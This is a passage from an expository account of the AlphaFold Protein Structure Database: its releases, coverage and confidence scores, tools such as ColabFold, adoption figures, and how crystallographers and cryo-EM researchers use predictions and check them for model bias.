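DeepMind made the predictions, and EMBL-EBI stored and distributed them. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* (Varadi, Anyango and colleagues, 2021) lists the first release by species. Soybean had the most predictions, 55,799, and humans had 23,391. In December 2021 the partners added most of Swiss-Prot, the part of the UniProt catalogue that curators check by hand. In January 2022 they added the proteomes (full sets of proteins) of organisms on the World Health Organization's priority lists, bringing the total to about 1 million. On 28 July 2022 they released most of the rest of UniProt, bringing the total to more than 214 million predictions from about a million species.

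DeepMind limited its computation to reach that number. According to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023), DeepMind ran five versions of the network on each protein from Swiss-Prot or the selected proteomes and kept the most confident result, but ran only one version on the rest of UniProt. For these remaining proteins, it also lowered the maximum length from 2,700 residues to 1,280. The database excluded viral proteins, very short chains and sequences containing non-standard amino acids.

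A temporary numerical bug spoiled about 4% of the predictions in the July 2022 release (roughly 8.6 million structures), and the partners replaced them in November. The faulty structures had low pLDDT scores, which gave users some warning. But low scores are also common in stretches of protein with no fixed shape, so a user could have mistaken the error for a property of the protein.

Callaway (2022), in *‘The entire protein universe’*, reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could see the database being updated every year. Instead it fell several years behind UniProt, until an update described by Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025) in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* matched it to a 2025 UniProt release. The update also added isoforms, the variant proteins that a cell can make from one gene, and the sequence alignments behind the predictions. By September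 2026, the home page of EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* gave a total of over 260 million predictions. The collection now included complexes of viral proteins and predictions made by outside groups, but it was no longer the largest of its kind. In May 2026, Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, had reported on a much bigger atlas made with another program, ESMFold2.

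### What the human predictions covered

On the day the database opened, DeepMind and EMBL-EBI published an analysis of the human predictions, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021). It reported that AlphaFold 2 had produced a full-length structure for 98.5% of human proteins. The share of residues predicted with high confidence was much smaller.

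| Human proteome, July 2021 | Share |
|---|---|
| Proteins with a full-length prediction | 98.5% |
| Residues with any prediction | 92.5% |
| Residues with pLDDT above 70 (backbone generally correct) | 58.0% |
| Residues with pLDDT above 90 (side chains usually correct too) | 35.7% |
| Proteins with a confident prediction for at least three-quarters of their length | 43.8% |
| Residues that experimental structures already covered | 17% |

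The first two rows differ because most of the missing proteins were very long. More than a third of human residues had coordinates in the database but no confident structure. The files give a position for every atom regardless of confidence, and long stretches with pLDDT below 50 look like loose ribbons in a viewer. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues advised users to read these ribbons as a prediction of disorder, not as a shape. An earlier study had estimated that 37% to 50% of human residues are disordered, so much of the shortfall reflects disorder rather than a failure of the method. Some of the low-scoring stretches probably take a fixed shape only when they bind another protein, and in others the network failed.

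A single high-confidence prediction could be informative. Glucose-6-phosphatase carries out the last step in the body's glucose production, and the team knew of no experimental structure for it. The prediction, which had a median pLDDT of 95.5, placed a glutamate in the enzyme's binding pocket that, as far as the team knew, no one had discussed before. The team proposed that this residue might help to open and close the pocket, a hypothesis that experiments would have to test.

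### Why the count overstates the gain

Some of the predictions covered structures that biologists could already model by homology, using similar proteins in the PDB. In *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold*, Porta-Pardo, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues (2022) counted such models along with experimental structures. They found that structural coverage of human residues rose from 48% to 76%, with low-confidence AlphaFold models accounting for 7 points of the rise. Under a stricter standard, which required either a PDB structure with at least half its sequence in common or a pLDDT above 90, coverage rose from 31% to 50%. AlphaFold provided predictions for 98.5% of human proteins, but only 19% of human residues gained high-quality coverage that they had lacked.

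The number of human proteins with no structural information fell from 5,027 to 29. But AlphaFold 2 predicted more than half of the chain with very high confidence for only 1,408 of those 5,027 proteins. High-confidence coverage of genes that drive cancer rose by 6 to 8 percentage points, less than average, because structural biologists had already concentrated on them.

Less-studied organisms gained more structural coverage than humans did, but as in humans, many of the newly covered residues had low confidence scores. *A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications* compared the database with an existing collection of homology models for 11 species. AlphaFold 2 added coordinates for an average of 44% of residues, but only about 25% of all residues were both new and confidently predicted.

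EMBL-EBI rated about 35% of the 214 million predictions in the full July 2022 release as highly accurate and another 45% as good enough for many uses. The remaining 20% or so, more than 40 million entries, met neither standard. Many of the entries are also similar, because related organisms have related proteins. Researchers later grouped the predictions by sequence and shape, set aside fragments, and found 2.3 million clusters with at least two members.

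The viral complexes added in 2026 show the same shrinkage on a smaller scale. In *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes*, Han, Narain and colleagues obtained 8,028 confident predictions of paired proteins. Grouping similar contact surfaces reduced these to 1,598 types, 471 of which had no detectable counterpart in the PDB.

A predicted entry also contains less than a typical experimental one. Most PDB structures include a ligand, and many show several proteins bound together. The 214 million predictions of 2022 were all single chains without ligands.

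### Looking up a structure

DeepMind had published its code, so anyone with the right computer could have made these predictions, but the human proteome alone took 930 days of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines. Jan Kosinski, a structural modeller at EMBL Hamburg, told a press briefing in July 2022 that his team had spent three weeks predicting the proteome of one pathogen and could now download the predictions instead. Eduard Porta-Pardo, who led the coverage study, told Callaway that he had used many AlphaFold models without running the program.

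Many users didn't need to visit the database. It files each prediction under the protein's UniProt accession, the code biologists already use to look up its sequence and function, and other websites can request a model by that code. By November 2021 UniProt and three other widely used protein databases were displaying AlphaFold models on their pages, so a biologist checking a protein's function would come across a structure too. EMBL-EBI's licence allows both academic and commercial use.

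The website also displayed the confidence scores prominently. It colours each residue by its pLDDT, in four bands divided at 90, 70 and 50. A square plot below the model shows the PAE, which indicates the network's confidence in the arrangement of the domains. Selecting part of the plot highlights the matching part of the structure.

People who downloaded predictions in bulk saw less of this confidence information. Each structure file contains the pLDDT scores, but the PAE comes in a separate file that takes some programming to read. As of 2023, EMBL-EBI's public download area for whole proteomes did not include the PAE files, so people who used it could see which residues were reliable but not whether two domains were in the right arrangement. The complete collection on Google's cloud service included the PAE files, but it was 23 terabytes and took about two and a half days to download on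 a fast connection.

Varadi and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that many potential users had little experience with structural data and might not understand the limits of a prediction. EMBL-EBI now offers an online course. It also scheduled a webinar series, *AlphaFold in practice*, for October and November 2026, and invited researchers to present their own projects on subjects such as antibiotic resistance and screening chemical libraries.

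### ColabFold and the faster search

The database had no predictions for newly discovered sequences, for proteins that users had designed themselves, or for how two proteins fit together. Anyone who needed these had to run AlphaFold 2 themselves, which required more than 2 terabytes of sequence databases, a search that could take hours for one protein, and a graphics processor with a lot of memory.

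*ColabFold* (Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues, 2022) removed most of these obstacles. It runs in a web browser on Google Colaboratory, which provides free access to graphics processors. The user pastes in a sequence, and a remote server finds related sequences and returns the alignment. DeepMind's own Colaboratory version searched a smaller collection with the slower original software and made less accurate predictions.

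The search for related sequences had been the slowest step for most proteins. ColabFold replaced AlphaFold 2's search programs with MMseqs2, which is 40 to 60 times faster. Part of this gain comes from searching in two stages, which alone makes the search about ten times faster. UniProt's sequences fall into groups of close relatives, and MMseqs2 first compares the target with one representative sequence per group, which takes 29.3 million comparisons instead of 277.5 million. It then aligns only the members of the groups that matched.

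The program repeats the search three times. After each round it builds a profile, a table of which amino acids tend to occur at each position, and uses it to find more distant relatives in the next. It then uses the final profile to search sequences from soil, seawater and other environments. The server keeps its index of the databases in memory, so it doesn't have to reload them for every user.

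Finally, a filter removes near-duplicate sequences and keeps a varied sample of the rest. The smaller alignment fits on the modest machines that Google lends out, and predictions usually lose little accuracy as long as the remaining sequences are varied.

On the CASP14 targets, ColabFold's average TM-score was 0.887, against 0.888 for AlphaFold 2. Its shortcuts occasionally reduced accuracy. On one target it scored only 0.457, and switching off one of the search filters raised this to 0.872. ColabFold predicted a single protein about five times faster than AlphaFold 2. This speed-up was smaller than that of the search alone because the network still had to run. Mirdita and colleagues saved more time on large batches, for example by stopping as soon as a prediction reached a pLDDT of 85. With these changes, they predicted the structures of 1,762 proteins from a heat-loving microbe in 48 hours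 on one graphics processor.

Researchers with no background in prediction began using such tools within months. *Peering Into Candida albicans Pir Protein Function and Comparative Genomics*, a 2022 paper on a family of fungal proteins, describes using ColabFold for quick drafts and DeepMind's browser version of AlphaFold for the predictions themselves.

### Keeping predictions apart from experiments

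A 2006 rule barred purely computed models from the PDB, however accurate they were, so AlphaFold 2's predictions stayed in their own database. Researchers who made predictions themselves could deposit them in ModelArchive. Entry names help to prevent confusion between predictions and PDB structures. An AlphaFold Database name, such as AF-Q6QM28-F1-v6, contains the UniProt accession and a version number, whereas PDB entries have traditionally had four-character codes.

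The file format was a less obvious source of confusion. The old PDB format has no place for a confidence score, so the database puts pLDDT, where higher numbers mean more confidence, in the B-factor column. In a crystal structure, higher numbers in that column mean that an atom's position is more blurred. Software that treats a prediction as a crystal structure will therefore show the prediction's most reliable parts as the least certain.

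ModelCIF, an extension of the PDB's newer format, solves this by giving confidence scores their own field. AlphaFold Database files use it, and wwPDB's *2026 News* (2026) lists a ModelCIF working group among the archive's task forces.

3D-Beacons, a network of structure databases, lets users search separate archives together for a protein's experimental and predicted structures, and shows which database supplied each one. RCSB PDB's website also displays AlphaFold models beside experimental structures. It labels the models as computed, and they are not part of the PDB archive.

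### Visits, citations and use

Most early adoption figures counted visits. Hassabis (2022) wrote in *AlphaFold reveals the structure of the protein universe* that more than 500,000 researchers from 190 countries had used the database in its first year to view over 2 million structures. The database held only about 1 million structures until the day of that announcement, so the 2 million must include repeat views.

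In November 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported over 3 million researchers, and in the same week Bertoni and colleagues reported 4,501,953 users of the website. Web statistics often count one person with two devices as two users, which might explain part of the gap. Neither number measures how many visitors used the predictions they saw. Bertoni and colleagues also reported just over 18,000 downloads of whole proteomes, which are a better sign of serious computational work.

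Citations also rose quickly. The two *Nature* papers, on the method and on the human proteome, had more than 4,000 between them by July 2022. By November 2025, Google DeepMind counted over 35,000 papers that cited AlphaFold 2 and claimed that about 200,000 used elements of it, which must include much indirect use. Citations are weak evidence of use, since many papers mention AlphaFold 2 only as background and some authors use a prediction without citing it.

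*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) matched PDB entries to the papers that describe them. Of the structures deposited in 2024, 20.5% came with a paper that cited AlphaFold 2. The rate was 38.7% for cryo-EM structures and 20.2% for crystal structures, but these two figures must have a different base from the overall figure, because together they would average well above 20.5%. Uptake among structural biologists rose fast and then levelled off. A standard adoption curve fitted to the first 18 months of data predicted the plateau.

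The most direct evidence of use comes from the starting models crystallographers chose for molecular replacement. *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, examines newly solved crystal structures of proteins with no similar structure in the PDB. By the end of the study period, more than half of them had used a template derived from AlphaFold. Predictions were most useful for these proteins, so the share among all crystal structures would be lower.

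Biologists outside structural biology also made more use of protein structures. Sun and colleagues used a language model to classify papers that mention genes, and estimated what share used structural information. That share grew by 0.10 percentage points a year before AlphaFold 2 and by 0.46 points a year afterwards, with most of the later growth coming from papers that cited AlphaFold.

Adoption was uneven. Over 1 million of the 3 million researchers in Google DeepMind's count, or about a third, were in low- and middle-income countries, although most of the world's people live there. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) cites research by Yu showing that the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold 2. Virologists at first got almost nothing from the database and had to make their own predictions.

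Early drug research also showed little response. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to particular proteins. They found no shift, in the three years after the release, toward proteins whose first structure came from AlphaFold 2. Their estimates are noisy, and drug companies keep many such tests private, so some use of the predictions may be missing from their data.

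## 2021 to 2024: Using predictions to solve experimental structures

Crystallographers could use AlphaFold 2's predictions without first deciding how far to trust them. They already solved most crystal structures by molecular replacement, which takes phases from a known, similar structure, and they could now use a prediction instead. A badly wrong prediction would usually not fit the diffraction data. If the prediction was nearly correct, the resulting density map would be clear enough to show where it needed correcting.

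The starting structure, or search model, can be imperfect. As a rule of thumb, Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, suggest that its backbone should lie within about 1–2 Å of the true position over about half of the structure. The requirement also depends on the resolution of the data. McCoy, Sammito and Read (2022), in *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*, explain that a single atom can be enough at resolutions better than about 1 Å, but at lower resolution the model must account for more of the scattering.

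### Preparing a prediction

A raw AlphaFold file makes a poor search model. Its confidence scores (pLDDT) are in the B-factor column, where high numbers normally mean blurred atoms. Software that reads the file unchanged therefore gives the least weight to the parts predicted with the most confidence. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, the two main software suites for crystallography, CCP4 and Phenix, now convert the scores when they import a prediction.

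Terwilliger, Millan Nebot and Croll describe the Phenix conversion in *Processing AlphaFold2, RoseTTAFold and other predicted models*. The program first turns pLDDT into an estimated error Δ in ångströms, using an empirical formula, and then turns the error into a B-factor by a standard relation:

$$\Delta = 1.5\,e^{4(0.7-\text{pLDDT}/100)}\qquad\qquad B=\frac{8\pi^2}{3}\,\Delta^2$$

An atom with a high B-factor contributes little to the fine detail in the diffraction pattern. For detail of size d, its contribution falls to $e^{-B/4d^2}$ of full strength. The last column of the table below gives this fraction for 3 Å detail.

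| pLDDT | Estimated error (Å) | B-factor (Å²) | Contribution at 3 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.67 | 12 | 72% |
| 70 | 1.50 | 59 | 19% |
| 50 | 3.34 | 293 | 0.03% |

Without the conversion, software would treat pLDDT scores as B-factors. At 3 Å, a doubtful atom with a pLDDT of 50 would then count for three times as much as a reliable one with a pLDDT of 90.

In *Putting AlphaFold models to work with phenix.process_predicted_model and ISOLDE*, Oeffner, Croll and colleagues (2022) found that deleting residues with very low confidence is often better than giving them less weight. By default, Phenix removes residues with a pLDDT below 70. The formula that estimates error from pLDDT applies to alpha carbons, and the other atoms in low-confidence regions are probably further out of place. Loose stretches of chain can also overlap with neighbouring molecules in the crystal.

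Using the whole prediction for human exonuclease 5, an enzyme that cuts DNA, Phaser, the program that places the model, found the correct placement but rejected it because of clashes. Without the low-confidence residues, Phaser accepted the placement. The log-likelihood gain (LLG), which measures how much better the model explains the data than randomly placed atoms would, rose from 582 to 676.

The crystallographer may also need to split the model into domains. Phaser moves each search model as a rigid body, so if a prediction has two good domains at the wrong angle to each other, they cannot both fit. The Phenix tool can use PAE to find the domains. It treats residues as points in a network and links two residues if their PAE is below about 5 Å, giving more weight to links with lower PAE. A clustering algorithm then finds groups of densely linked residues, and each group becomes a separate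 search model. In a protein with a PAE of 2 Å within each of two domains and 20 Å between them, no link would join the domains, so the program would separate them.

Oeffner and colleagues tried this on a 372-residue human RNA helicase, using data to 3.1 Å. Phaser failed to place the whole prediction but placed both domains once the program had separated them. For BamA, a bacterial membrane protein, the program's PAE method left the prediction in one piece at its default settings. Another method, which blurs the model into a low-resolution map and looks for separate blobs, gave three domains after the researchers adjusted the expected domain size. The LLG rose from 25 to 1,013.

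Splitting a model weakens the signal from each piece. The expected log-likelihood gain (LLG) depends on the square of the fraction of the structure the search model covers, so a domain with half the atoms gives about a quarter of the signal. If the predicted angle between domains is correct, keeping the model whole works better.

### Rebuilding the model and predicting again

After placing a predicted model, the crystallographer still has to correct it against the density map. Oeffner and colleagues did this with UNC-45, a fruit-fly protein shaped like a lopsided V. Its structure had been public since 2011, early enough to be in AlphaFold's training data, but in the prediction the V was still too wide and one end was about 15 Å out of place. After splitting the model and placing its domains, the researchers used ISOLDE, an interactive program that simulates the forces between atoms, to pull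 the full prediction into position. This first correction took a little over a minute. One loop had to move about 30 Å, and the whole job took about half a working day. The finished model fitted the data about as well as the published structure and had better geometry.

The researchers also found errors where the confidence scores were high. The density map clearly showed that the predicted side chains of a leucine and a tryptophan, with pLDDT scores of 93.9 and 90.5, were in the wrong orientations. Both residues lay far from the hinge, so the change in angle did not explain the errors.

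Terwilliger and colleagues fed the corrected model back into AlphaFold as the template for a new prediction. They then fitted that prediction to the data, rebuilt it and used the result as the next template. Their automatic program runs at least three cycles and stops when the model changes little.

In one example, the first prediction differed from the published structure by 2.9 Å. Rebuilding reduced the difference to 0.1 Å but recovered only 90% of the residues. AlphaFold then used the rebuilt model as a template for a new prediction, which matched 99% of the residues but had a larger average error of 0.5 Å. A crystallographer could combine the best parts of the rebuilt model and the new prediction.

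Repeated prediction reduced the median error in the predictions from 1.0 to 0.7 Å across many crystal structures, and from 2.5 to 1.6 Å in an earlier test on cryo-EM maps. It improved the finished crystal structures less. R-free, which measures fit to held-back data, improved in 88 of 187 cases, and its average fell from 0.33 to 0.31. Most of the benefit therefore came from the first prediction and from rebuilding programs that crystallographers already had.

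It is uncertain why a prediction made with a template can be more accurate than the template itself. *Improved AlphaFold modeling with implicit experimental information* offers two explanations. The template may give the network's attention mechanism additional information, or rebuilding may bring the model close enough to the true structure for AlphaFold to correct the remaining errors.

### Two tests on difficult crystals

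Two groups tested how often predictions could replace experimental phasing, using structures that other laboratories had already solved by single-wavelength anomalous diffraction (SAD). Crystallographers typically use this method, which relies on selenium or similar atoms, when they expect molecular replacement to fail. Terwilliger and colleagues averaged each pair of diffraction spots to remove the differences that reveal those atoms, then tried to solve the structures with predictions. Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden (2024), in *The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement*, tested a larger, later set and worked by hand on the cases their automatic procedure failed to solve.

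| | Terwilliger and colleagues | Keegan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structures | 215, released December 2021 to June 2022 | 406, deposited July 2022 to October 2023 |
| Minimum map correlation for success | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solved automatically | 187 (87%) | 356 (88%) |
| Solved after manual work | Not attempted | 394 (97%) |

The automatic success rates are almost the same, but they measure different things. Map correlation compares the new map with one calculated from the published structure, and a perfect match scores 1. Keegan and colleagues used a lower threshold because they were testing whether the search model was in the right place. Terwilliger and colleagues also rebuilt the structures, and their successful models included 90% of the residues on average.

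Keegan and colleagues found that existing PDB structures could have solved 145 of their 406 cases, so some were easier than the use of SAD would imply. Even if all 12 of their failures were among the other 261, predictions still solved 95% of the cases with no usable model in the PDB.

Both groups used the published structures to decide whether they had succeeded. A crystallographer with a new protein cannot do this, but could have suspected most of Terwilliger and colleagues' failures from the usual scores, because most had an R-free above 0.5, an LLG below 100 or both. The predictions' confidence scores (pLDDT) also gave some indication of the outcome before the search began. In successful cases, an average of 90% of the predicted residues had a pLDDT of at least 70, compared with 50% in failures.

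Every protein in the tests had already produced crystals and data good enough for someone to solve its structure, so the tests provide little evidence about proteins that do not crystallize.

### Remaining failures and the role of experimental phasing

Keegan and colleagues solved 38 structures after the automatic procedure failed, mainly by dividing predictions into smaller pieces. Four needed a model from ESMFold, which predicts a structure with a language model trained on protein sequences and does not need an alignment. One of these was a virus protein for which the AlphaFold models were very poor. The researchers had to predict several copies of the protein together for three other structures, and could solve another four only with older methods that build a structure up from short helices.

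Seven of the 12 unsolved structures contained coiled coils, in which long helices wind around one another, compared with 12% of the easily solved structures. These proteins are hard to predict because the helices have small irregularities and because it is uncertain how many wind together and in which directions. Some of the 12 also had few known relatives. But more than a third of the easily solved proteins had similarly few related sequences in their ColabFold alignments, so this shortage explains only part of the difficulty.

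Even an accurate model can be hard to place if the crystal's repeating unit contains many copies of the protein or the resolution is worse than about 3 Å. Three of the unsolved structures contained several metal ions, which AlphaFold 2 does not model. When AlphaFold 3 came out in 2024, Keegan and colleagues tried it on all 12 and readily solved one.

Oeffner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that experimental phasing was becoming a niche method. In the period Keegan and colleagues studied, crystallographers deposited 10,084 structures solved by molecular replacement and 408 solved by SAD. The 12 failures are about 0.1% of the combined total. Crystallographers therefore still used SAD much more often than they needed it for phases, although some had other reasons to use it, such as finding where metal ions bind.

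Keegan and colleagues suggested reserving experimental phasing for proteins that look hard to predict, judging by the number and variety of their known relatives. This can only be a rough guide, because other complications don't appear until researchers have grown the crystals and measured their diffraction.

Predictions have also helped where experimental phasing failed. *AlphaFold-assisted structure determination of a bacterial protein of unknown function* describes a protein whose selenium-labelled crystals did not diffract. Crystals soaked in heavier salts gave no usable signal either. The researchers split an AlphaFold prediction into its two domains and removed the long linker between them. The domain predicted with higher confidence gave a solution in all three crystal forms.

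### Fitting predictions into cryo-EM maps

Researchers building an atomic model into a cryo-EM map can start from a complete predicted chain. Software trims the prediction, splits it into domains and finds the best position for each one in the map. Scipion's *Phenix Rebuild Predicted Model protocol* explains that the software can then bend the full-length prediction to match the placed domains, stretching the residues between them to span any gap. These stretched residues mark the route of the chain until the program rebuilds them.

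By 2024, laboratories routinely used predictions to solve experimental structures. For *Structural basis of promoter recognition by Staphylococcus aureus RNA polymerase*, researchers fitted predictions of eight protein subunits into their maps and adjusted them in a model-building program, but they had to build the DNA by hand.

Predictions are most useful where the map is too blurred to show the details of the chain. At about 2 Å, the oxygen atom on each link of a protein's backbone appears as a bump that shows which way the link faces. At 3 Å the bump has disappeared, and a modeller can easily misorient the link by 90° or more. *The bad and the good of trends in model building and refinement* (2023) advises that confident predictions often make better starting models than ones built directly into maps worse than 2 Å. Starting from a prediction also avoids the common error of squeezing side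 chains into density that is too short for them.

Predictions can reveal mistakes in published models. In a register error, the modeller follows the chain correctly but assigns each stretch of density to residues a little too far along the sequence. *Using deep-learning predictions reveals a large number of register errors* describes a search of all cryo-EM and crystal structures in the PDB with resolutions between 3 and 5 Å. The researchers compared the distances between residues with AlphaFold's predictions and found thousands of likely errors. Automatic correction improved the fit to the map in most cases, which is experimental evidence that the predictions were right. The method can mislead if AlphaFold had few related sequences to work from, or if the protein is one of the rare ones that switch between folds.

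Predictions also help before an experiment starts. Researchers often work with a shortened version of a protein, called a construct, because floppy ends can prevent the protein from crystallizing. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend using the confidence scores to decide where to cut, since low pLDDT can mark a floppy end and PAE can show where a domain stops. They did not test how many more proteins crystallize as a result. Crystallization was one of the steps where the Seattle centre had lost many of its proteins, so even a modest improvement would save work.

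Researchers can also use predictions to identify proteins in a map. Some maps, especially those of large assemblies inside cells, show density that researchers cannot assign to a particular protein. Before AlphaFold, they could test a candidate by fitting it into the density only if they had an experimental structure or a good homology model of it. With predictions, they could try almost any protein known to belong to the assembly.

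### The human nuclear pore complex

The nuclear pore complex controls traffic between a cell's nucleus and the rest of the cell. It weighs about 120 megadaltons, roughly 2,000 times as much as a typical protein, and contains about 1,000 protein molecules of some 30 kinds. Most of them form a scaffold of three stacked rings, each with eight repeating units called spokes, set into the double membrane around the nucleus. In *AI-based structure prediction empowers integrative structural analysis of human nuclear pores*, Mosalaganti, Obarska-Kosinska and colleagues combined new microscope data with predictions to build a nearly complete model of the scaffold.

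The team used cryo-electron tomography, in which a microscope photographs a frozen sample from many angles and software reconstructs it in three dimensions. They imaged membranes purified from human cells, collecting a dataset about five times larger than their earlier one. They averaged data from thousands of pores to reach a resolution of about 12 Å for two of the rings, and used an older 23 Å map for the third. They also imaged pores inside intact cells, where the inner ring was 54 nanometres wide, compared with 42 in the purified membranes.

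A 12 Å map shows the shapes of large domains but not the path of a protein chain, so the team needed good models of the individual proteins. Many of the experimental structures had gaps, and some of the proteins had no structure at all. The team predicted the structures of most of the proteins with AlphaFold and used ColabFold to predict how smaller groups of them fit together.

Before relying on the predictions, the team compared them with crystal structures from two companion studies that were not yet public, and determined the structure of one protein, NUP155, by cryo-EM. The NUP155 prediction had an lDDT of 91.6 out of 100 against the cryo-EM structure, although the flexible protein's overall shape differed somewhat. Loops too mobile to appear in the experimental structure had low pLDDT scores. The team also used ColabFold to model complexes of proteins that should not bind specifically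 to each other, and these models received low confidence scores.

The team then searched the maps with software for positions where each predicted piece fitted significantly better than elsewhere. The team used an earlier model as a guide but replaced all its parts with predictions.

| Human nuclear pore model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of protein included | 16 | 25 of about 30 |
| Mass included | 35 MDa | 70 MDa |
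| Share of the scaffold's mass | 46% | More than 90% |
| Share of the whole complex's mass | 30% | About 58% |

Other experiments supported several of the new assignments. No one had determined the structures of ALADIN and NDC1, two proteins that bind each other near the membrane. Their predicted complex fitted two positions in each spoke and matched the only density there that crossed the membrane. The researchers also fused ALADIN to an enzyme that tags nearby proteins in living cells, and NDC1 was one of the two proteins it tagged most strongly.

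The team tested another protein, NUP210, more directly. Eight copies of its predicted structure per spoke accounted for a ring of density in the space between the two membranes. When they imaged cells without the NUP210 gene, the ring was missing and the rest of the scaffold looked unchanged.

The model also showed how flexible protein segments tie the scaffold together. The team worked out which connections were geometrically possible and found that NUP35 joins neighbouring spokes, while NUP93 holds parts together within a spoke in the inner ring. They then simulated the pore for a microsecond. Without the scaffold, the hole in the membrane stayed open but narrowed. This suggests that the scaffold widens the hole rather than keeping the two membranes joined, which biologists had often assumed was its role.

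AlphaFold was only partly responsible for the increase in coverage. The larger dataset gave sharper maps, and a companion study, *Architecture of the linker-scaffold in the nuclear pore*, resolved uncertain positions in the scaffold by fitting experimental structures into maps of human and yeast pores. Predictions made it possible to fill in human proteins and contacts for which no experimental structure existed.

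The model is also incomplete. Neither AlphaFold nor RoseTTAFold gave a confident structure for POM121, a protein that helps anchor the pore, and some predicted combinations conflicted with other data. The model is missing most of the flexible protein chains that fill the central channel and control what passes through it.

The model is also more detailed than the experimental data. RCSB PDB's entry *Human nuclear pore complex (dilated)* gives a resolution of 50 Å for the wider form. A map this coarse can help position large pieces of the scaffold, but it cannot confirm the positions of individual atoms, which come from the predictions.

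### Model bias

Once predictions had made search models easy to obtain, crystallographers focused more on removing the bias those models introduce, according to *Solving protein structures by combining structure prediction, molecular replacement and direct methods*. This bias arises because the first phases come entirely from the search model, so the map can show features that are in the model but not in the crystal.

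If a prediction includes a loop in the wrong place, the map may show faint density there only because the phases came from the model. A crystallographer who takes this density as confirmation will keep the loop, and the next round of phases will include it again.

Predictions make this mistake harder to notice. A search model from a related protein has some wrong side chains, so when the correct ones appear in the map, the crystallographer knows that they came from the data. A prediction already has the correct sequence and all the side chains. Good geometry doesn't show that a prediction matches the crystal either, because predictions look convincing by the usual standards. In Terwilliger and colleagues' test, only 0.3% of the predictions' side chains had unlikely shapes, compared with 2% in the published structures.

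One misplaced loop hardly changes R-free, so crystallographers check for local errors with an omit map. They delete the doubtful part, refine the rest, and recalculate the phases without it. If density for the deleted part reappears, the data support it. The remaining atoms can retain some bias because they adjusted to the deleted part during earlier refinement, so stricter versions rebuild the model repeatedly with the region left out. *Averaged kick maps* describes a 1996 structure for which this approach removed the bias after ordinary maps had left the positions of side chains unclear.

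Medina, Jiménez and colleagues (2022), in *Verification*, extended the idea to the whole structure. Their program, ARCIMBOLDO_SHREDDER, cuts a prediction into many overlapping spheres and uses each one to calculate a starting map. It traces new parts of the chain only outside the sphere and discards the sphere. Combining the new parts gives a structure with nothing copied directly from the prediction. If a sphere is wrong, its phases usually do not produce a sensible extension.

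In nine test cases, the final phases had average errors between 19° and 50°, compared with about 90° for random phases. The calculations took from 15 minutes to 17 hours. They generally require data at 2.5 Å resolution or better, so crystallographers cannot use this check on many of the blurred maps where errors are hardest to see.

In cryo-EM, the atomic model does not normally alter the map, because the phases come from the images. But a prediction can still add details that the map is too coarse to confirm or rule out. *AlphaFold2 and CryoEM* (Hryc and Baker, 2022) describes tests of predictions on standard datasets and three virus maps. Hryc and Baker warned that predictions could lead to incorrect structures if researchers did not check them against the experimental data.

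At low resolution the standard checks can also fail, whether or not the model began as a prediction. Refinement programs often push a model toward normal backbone angles, and researchers then use the same angles to judge it. *The bad and the good of trends in model building and refinement* gives the example of a DNA-unwinding complex mapped at 3.8 Å resolution. In a sample of 135 residues, 15 backbone links faced the wrong way, but the usual check of backbone angles flagged only three. CaBLAM, which compares the directions of neighbouring links and was not a target of refinement, flagged all 15.

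Comparing an experimental model with an AlphaFold prediction can provide another check, but only if the model did not start from such a prediction. If it did, the two may agree only because nobody changed that part of the model. Researchers then need evidence from the map or from another experiment, such as the deletion of NUP210 in the nuclear pore study.

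## 2021 to 2024: Measuring how far predictions can be trusted

A crystallographer who starts from a prediction can correct it using diffraction data, but most biologists who download one have only the predicted structure and its confidence scores. They need to know how often confident predictions are wrong and whether errors show up in the scores.

### Trying predictions on ordinary tasks

Soon after the AlphaFold Database opened, 34 researchers tested its predictions on many of the tasks for which biologists already used protein structures. None of them worked at DeepMind, though several were at EMBL-EBI, which runs the database. Where they could, they ran the same software on predicted and experimental structures of the same protein and compared the results. They published their findings in 2022 as *A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications*.

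Across 11 species, AlphaFold predicted with high confidence 18,429 stretches of 100 to 500 residues, about the size of a typical domain, that the homology models used for comparison did not cover.

In one test, researchers used a program to search for binding pockets in predicted and experimental structures of 225 proteins whose binding sites were known. When the residues around a pocket in a prediction had an average pLDDT above 90, the pocket overlapped the known site as well as pockets found in experimental structures did. Pockets with lower averages generally missed the known site, and some were far too large. Users who ignored the scores could therefore have spent months designing a molecule to fit a false pocket.

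The assessment also used predictions to suggest protein functions. DEGS1, a human enzyme that helps make certain membrane fats, had no experimental structure and no usable template. The researchers searched the PDB for small groups of residues arranged as in the prediction. They found a match in the metal-binding site of another enzyme, although the two proteins share only 12% of their sequence. The match suggests where DEGS1 holds two metal ions.

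On average, the predictions worked about as well as experimental structures, provided users took the confidence scores into account. This result probably overstates AlphaFold's performance somewhat. Most of the tests required proteins with known structures, and AlphaFold 2's training data, which came from the PDB, probably included many of them or their close relatives.

The researchers also found an error in a confident prediction while refitting a cryo-EM structure of a complex that helps start protein synthesis. One tryptophan with a pLDDT of 86 faced the wrong way. In the prediction it formed a hydrogen bond with an aspartate, but the map showed it bonding to a glutamate. Both arrangements looked reasonable, so nobody could have found the error without the map.

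### Comparing predictions with density maps

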